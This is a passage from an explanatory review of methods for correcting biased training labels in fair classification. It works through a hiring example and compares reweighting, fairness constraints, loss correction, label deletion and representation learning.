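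Unlike a uniform flip rate, this kind of bias removes a smaller share of favourable labels from strong applicants. Dividing the odds by 3 turns a 90% chance into 75% and a 50% chance into 25%. That may be more realistic, since Braun and colleagues found that extra credentials protected some applicants. But the correction is inexact if the managers flip labels at a uniform rate, as in the example. Equalising the groups' average scores in that case raises promising group B applicants' scores from 48% to 72%, which is above a 50% threshold but still below the 80% of group A's promising applicants.

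Jiang and Nachum prove that the weighted model approaches the intended labels as data accumulate, if their assumptions hold and λ is correct. However, their bound on the error shrinks very slowly. With ten features, halving it takes about 17 million times as many records, although the bound improves if the data vary in fewer ways than the number of features suggests.

Their only test against known correct labels used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They relabelled a random 20% of the training images as "2" and set the method a target of 10% 2s among its predictions. It classified 96.2% of test images correctly, compared with 88.2% for an uncorrected model and 97.9% for one trained on the true labels. This corruption violates their assumption, under which an image with no chance of being a 2 would never be labelled "2". The result suggests some robustness, but they gave the method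 the correct target rate, which an employer would have to assume.

On German credit records, reweighting cut the violation of demographic parity from 0.077 to 0.014. It raised the error rate against the recorded labels from 24.9% to 25.2%. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) notes that it is still hard to tell when reweighting works on real data, because such data contain societal biases.

### A fairness constraint that recovers the best rule

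Blum and Stangl do not change the labels or weights. They consider only classifiers that satisfy equal opportunity on the biased records, and choose the one that makes the fewest mistakes on those records. The table shows how many mistakes each of three possible rules makes at Brook.

| Rule | Mistakes, group A | Mistakes, group B | Total | Share of hired applicants accepted, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
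| Accept promising applicants | 40 | 64 | 104 | 80% and 80% |
| Accept only group A's promising applicants | 40 | 60 | 100 | 80% and 0% |
| Refuse everyone | 100 | 60 | 160 | 0% and 0% |

Without a constraint, the classifier would choose the second rule. Equal opportunity rules that out, and refusing everyone makes too many mistakes in group A, so the classifier accepts promising applicants from both groups, which is the best rule for the intended labels. This rule satisfies equal opportunity because the managers rejected able applicants in group B at the same rate whether or not they were promising. As a result, 80% of those they hired from group B are promising, the same share as among all its able applicants.

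The proof keeps the assumptions of their bias model: equally qualified groups, the same error rate *e* in both, and flips that are unrelated to the features once ability is fixed. If no files are missing, the remaining condition on the flip rate *v* simplifies to

*v* < (1 − 2*e*) / (2*r*(1 − *e*)),

where *r* is group B's share of the applicants. This is the earlier limit for an unconstrained classifier divided by *r*. With *e* at 0.2, the limit rises from 0.375 to 0.75 for two groups of equal size. If group B makes up less than three-eighths of applicants, the constraint works at any flip rate below 1. Correctly labelled applicants from group A hold the classifier in place.

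Brook's earlier shortlist satisfied equal opportunity on the recorded labels but accepted only half as many of group B's able applicants. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that a model cannot predict which able applicants the managers will reject. Brook's model could, since it shortlisted only people the managers had hired. Equal opportunity also failed in Baumann's simulation, which breaks the same assumption because the bias changed only the labels of women near the cut-off.

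Blum and Stangl write that demographic parity cannot recover the best rule, which is true when files are missing, because the surviving files contain the wrong mix of people. But if the managers only flip labels, the best rule accepts half of each group at Brook, so it also satisfies demographic parity. Working through the mistakes gives the same limit on *v*.

They also show that a simple form of reweighting, which equalises the groups' recorded rates, can fail when flipped labels and missing files have opposite effects on those rates and cancel out. Suppose 20 of 80 group B applicants are qualified and the best rule identifies them perfectly. The managers reject half of the 20, and Brook loses two-thirds of the unqualified applicants' files. Ten of the remaining 40 files have favourable labels, which matches the true rate of 25%, so the weights don't change. But only half of the qualified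 applicants have favourable labels, and one more flip would lead the classifier to reject them all.

### Correcting the loss

If Brook knew its flip rates, it could correct for them directly. Wang, Liu and Levy adapt an established method to groups in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*. As before, *d* is the chance that a favourable label flips down and *u* the chance that an unfavourable one flips up. Let *L*(yes) be the model's loss if the right answer is yes, and *L*(no) its loss if the right answer is no. Training replaces the usual loss with

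- [(1 − *u*)*L*(yes) − *dL*(no)] / (1 − *d* − *u*) for a favourable recorded label,
- [(1 − *d*)*L*(no) − *uL*(yes)] / (1 − *d* − *u*) for an unfavourable one.

On average, these equal the loss on the intended labels. In Brook's group B, *d* is 0.4 and *u* is 0, so each favourable label counts as 1.67 yeses and −0.67 noes, and each unfavourable label counts as one no. The promising applicants' 48 favourable and 52 unfavourable labels therefore add up to 80 yeses and 20 noes. The model scores them at 80%, the same as in group A, so this correction fixes both the ranking and the decision.

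The score depends heavily on the assumed flip rate, *d*. It would be 69% if Brook assumed a rate of 0.3 and 96% if Brook assumed 0.5.

Wang, Liu and Levy estimate the rates by training a classifier on the recorded labels and looking for people whose labels differ from its confident predictions. This method can count ordinary unpredictability as bias. On Brook's figures, it would estimate that 52% of group B's favourable labels were flipped to unfavourable and 12% of its unfavourable labels to favourable, when the true figures are 40% and zero. It would also give flip rates of 20% in each direction for group A, where every label is correct.

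The researchers tested the method by flipping each group's training labels at a different rate and keeping the test labels clean. On the Adult income data, with an average flip rate of 38%, a fairness-constrained model without correction for the flips was 76% accurate, and its error rates differed by 8.4 points between groups. Loss correction with the true flip rates raised accuracy to 81% and cut the gap to 1.5 points. With estimated rates, the gap was about as small, but accuracy was only 76%. On German credit records, the correction widened the gap from 2.7 to about 11 points, perhaps because the dataset is small.

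They also tested a variant called group-weighted peer loss, which subtracts the model's loss on randomly mismatched people and labels. It needs only the sum *d* + *u* for each group. On the credit data, it eliminated the gap with 70% accuracy, about what a model would get by classifying everyone as a good risk.

### When a constraint does harm

Wang, Liu and Levy warn that a fairness constraint can make decisions worse if it ignores label errors. Suppose half of each group is qualified, and a rule accepts 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified people in both groups. Group A's labels are correct, but 30% of group B's qualified people are labelled unqualified, and 30% of its unqualified people are labelled qualified. Only 70% of the people labelled qualified in group B are actually qualified, so the rule accepts 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62% of them, compared with 80% in group A. If the constraint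 requires these two rates to be equal, a rule that treats both groups alike can meet it only by accepting qualified and unqualified people at the same rate. Blum and Stangl's constraint avoids this problem because the managers in their model never give an unqualified person a favourable label.

In an experiment on the Adult data, the researchers flipped 30% of women's labels in both directions and left men's labels alone. Requiring equal true positive rates lowered accuracy for men from 80% to 73% and for women from 92% to 88%. The false positive rate rose from 47% to 84% for men and from 53% to 78% for women.

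Their proposed repair, a constraint adjusted for the flip rates, is flawed because its formula treats a model's prediction as unrelated to a person's true label once the recorded label is known. This contradicts their assumption that flips don't depend on the features. In the Brook example, the best rule accepts 80% of group B's able applicants, but the formula gives 63%. The corrected loss does not depend on this step.

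### Deleting suspect labels

In *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning*, Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2023) delete labels that look wrong. They train a separate classifier for each group and score everyone with a model that has not seen their label. An unfavourable label is suspect if the person scores at least as high as the average for people in the same group with favourable labels. A favourable label is suspect if the person scores no higher than the group's average for people with unfavourable labels.

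In Brook's group B, those averages are 41% and 25%. The method deletes the 52 unfavourable labels of promising applicants, 32 of which are wrong, and the 12 favourable labels of the other applicants, all of which are correct. It also deletes 40 correct labels from group A. Every promising applicant left in either group then has a favourable label, so a new classifier ranks the two groups equally. But the same records could come from a group in which only 48 of the 100 promising applicants can do the job, and the method would delete the same labels.

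The researchers compared their method with ordinary confident learning, which uses one classifier for everyone. On data for 10,000 simulated people, their method found more of the label errors and deleted fewer correct labels. The ordinary method left the minority with a higher share of wrongly unfavourable labels than random deletion did, because its classifier mostly reflected the majority.

They also tested their method on annotations of hate speech against young adults and older people. The suspect labels came from a single survey question, and the better ones from a measure covering eight aspects of hate speech, with inconsistent raters removed. The method again found more errors than ordinary confident learning, with similar precision. Because the errors came from real annotators, this test is more realistic than most in this field. However, they checked only the cleaned labels, not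 the decisions of a model trained on them.

A later method, *GFLC* (2025), uses a graph to correct labels instead of deleting them. It allows label errors to depend on a person's features and aims for demographic parity.

### Inferring labels while learning the representation

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) address the labels and the representation together in *De-Biased Representation Learning for Fairness with Unreliable Labels*. They split an autoencoder's code into two parts. One part is trained to predict the sensitive attribute, and a penalty keeps the other part independent of it. A decoder then infers a cleaner label from the independent part.

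Training relies less on a recorded label if the sensitive part predicts it well. The label's weight is 1 minus its probability as predicted from the sensitive part alone. If an applicant's predicted chance of refusal is 90% and the officer did refuse, the weight is 0.1. This is reasonable if the groups are equally qualified. If they are not, group membership also helps to predict correct labels, and the method gives those less weight too. The researchers also increased one of the penalties when they added more bias, so a firm would need a rough idea of how biased its labels are to set that penalty.

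In *Fair Representation Learning with Unreliable Labels*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) revised the design and compared it with other methods. The table shows the gap between groups in favourable predictions, in percentage points. With correct labels, the gap is 2 points in the simulated data and 20 in the Adult data.

| Method | Simulated data, 10% flipped | Simulated data, 40% flipped | Adult, 40% flipped | Accuracy, Adult, 40% flipped |
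|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder, ordinary head | 3 | 23 | 42 | 75.4% |
| Autoencoder that separates out the group, ordinary head | 8 | 23 | 37 | 76.3% |
| Group-weighted peer loss | 1 | 4 | 20 | 74.3% |
| Their representation, ordinary head | 3 | 5 | 33 | 74.8% |
| Their inferred labels | 2 | 3 | 19 | 80.9% |

The plain autoencoder is a direct test of a representation learned without labels, and it gave little protection at high flip rates. On the Adult data, even the researchers' own representation led to a 33-point gap when they trained an ordinary head on the biased labels. With their inferred labels, the gap was 19 points. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary network trained end to end on the biased labels, so we can't tell whether the plain autoencoder did better than one.

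The researchers conclude that biased labels produce biased output "no matter how fair the learned *z* is", where *z* is the representation. This claim is too strong, because decisions based only on a group-independent representation must select each group at the same rate. The large gaps mean that these representations still contained information about group membership.

They also report that existing fair representations become random or "degenerated" when the labels are biased. But their illustration shows a representation that separates people clearly by their ideal labels and looks mixed up only when coloured by the recorded ones. In that example, the representation kept the useful information, and a head trained on better labels could have used it.

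In another test, they flipped labels more often near the decision boundary to imitate bias in borderline cases. The plain autoencoder's gap stayed at about 16 points. But as they describe it, the chance of a flip depended only on distance from the boundary, not on group, so the flips were closer to random noise than to label bias.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Towards Fairness with Data Selection*, use a pretrained model to help choose training examples. At each step, the method is meant to select a tenth of the examples, favouring those whose labels are hard for the current model to predict but plausible according to the pretrained model, with an adjustment for differences between groups. It requires neither known flip rates nor a clean set of labels. On photographs of celebrities with 40% of labels flipped, it was 85% accurate at detecting heavy make-up, with a 20-point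 gap between the sexes. Training on randomly chosen examples gave 81% accuracy and a 31-point gap, while the pretrained model alone was 62% accurate, with a 61-point gap. An employer could try the same method with a general language model, but the model's associations between sex and occupation might influence which hiring decisions were selected for training.

### What each method has to know

In Adriaensen and colleagues' method, the user writes the assumed bias as a short logic program, which can describe errors in the features as well as the labels. When they tested models on unbiased data, the method came close to their best-case baseline. The other methods rely on similar assumptions that are less explicit.

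| Method | What the firm must know or assume | Whose group it must know |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Intended labels meet a fairness condition, and bias multiplies the odds | Past applicants |
| Equal-opportunity constraint | Groups are equally qualified and equally predictable, and flips are unrelated to the features | Past applicants, and new ones unless their features reveal it |
| Loss correction | Flip rates in each group | Past applicants |
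| Deleting suspect labels | Labels that clash with the features are mostly wrong | Past applicants |
| Inferring labels with the representation | Labels that the group predicts are suspect, and roughly how many are wrong | Past applicants |
| FairAll | The intended label is independent of group | Past and new applicants |
| Rubric | Experts can list the relevant criteria | Nobody |
| A small set of better labels | Some assessors do not share the managers' bias | People in the sample |

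Pretraining without labels doesn't require this knowledge, but it also doesn't identify the wrong labels. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* describes a "crucial unmet need" for mitigation without knowledge of the true labels or the bias.

The most direct way to get the missing information is to collect a small set of better labels. Suppose unbiased assessors re-examine 200 randomly chosen group B applicants and find 100 who can do the job, 40 of whom the managers had rejected. The estimated flip rate is 40%, with a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 50%. After loss correction, the score for promising applicants could then be anywhere from about 69% to 95%, so Brook would need a larger sample to rank the groups reliably. The same sample could also indicate whether the managers' bias affected strong applicants. If it didn't, reweighting would suit Brook better than loss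 correction with a single flip rate.
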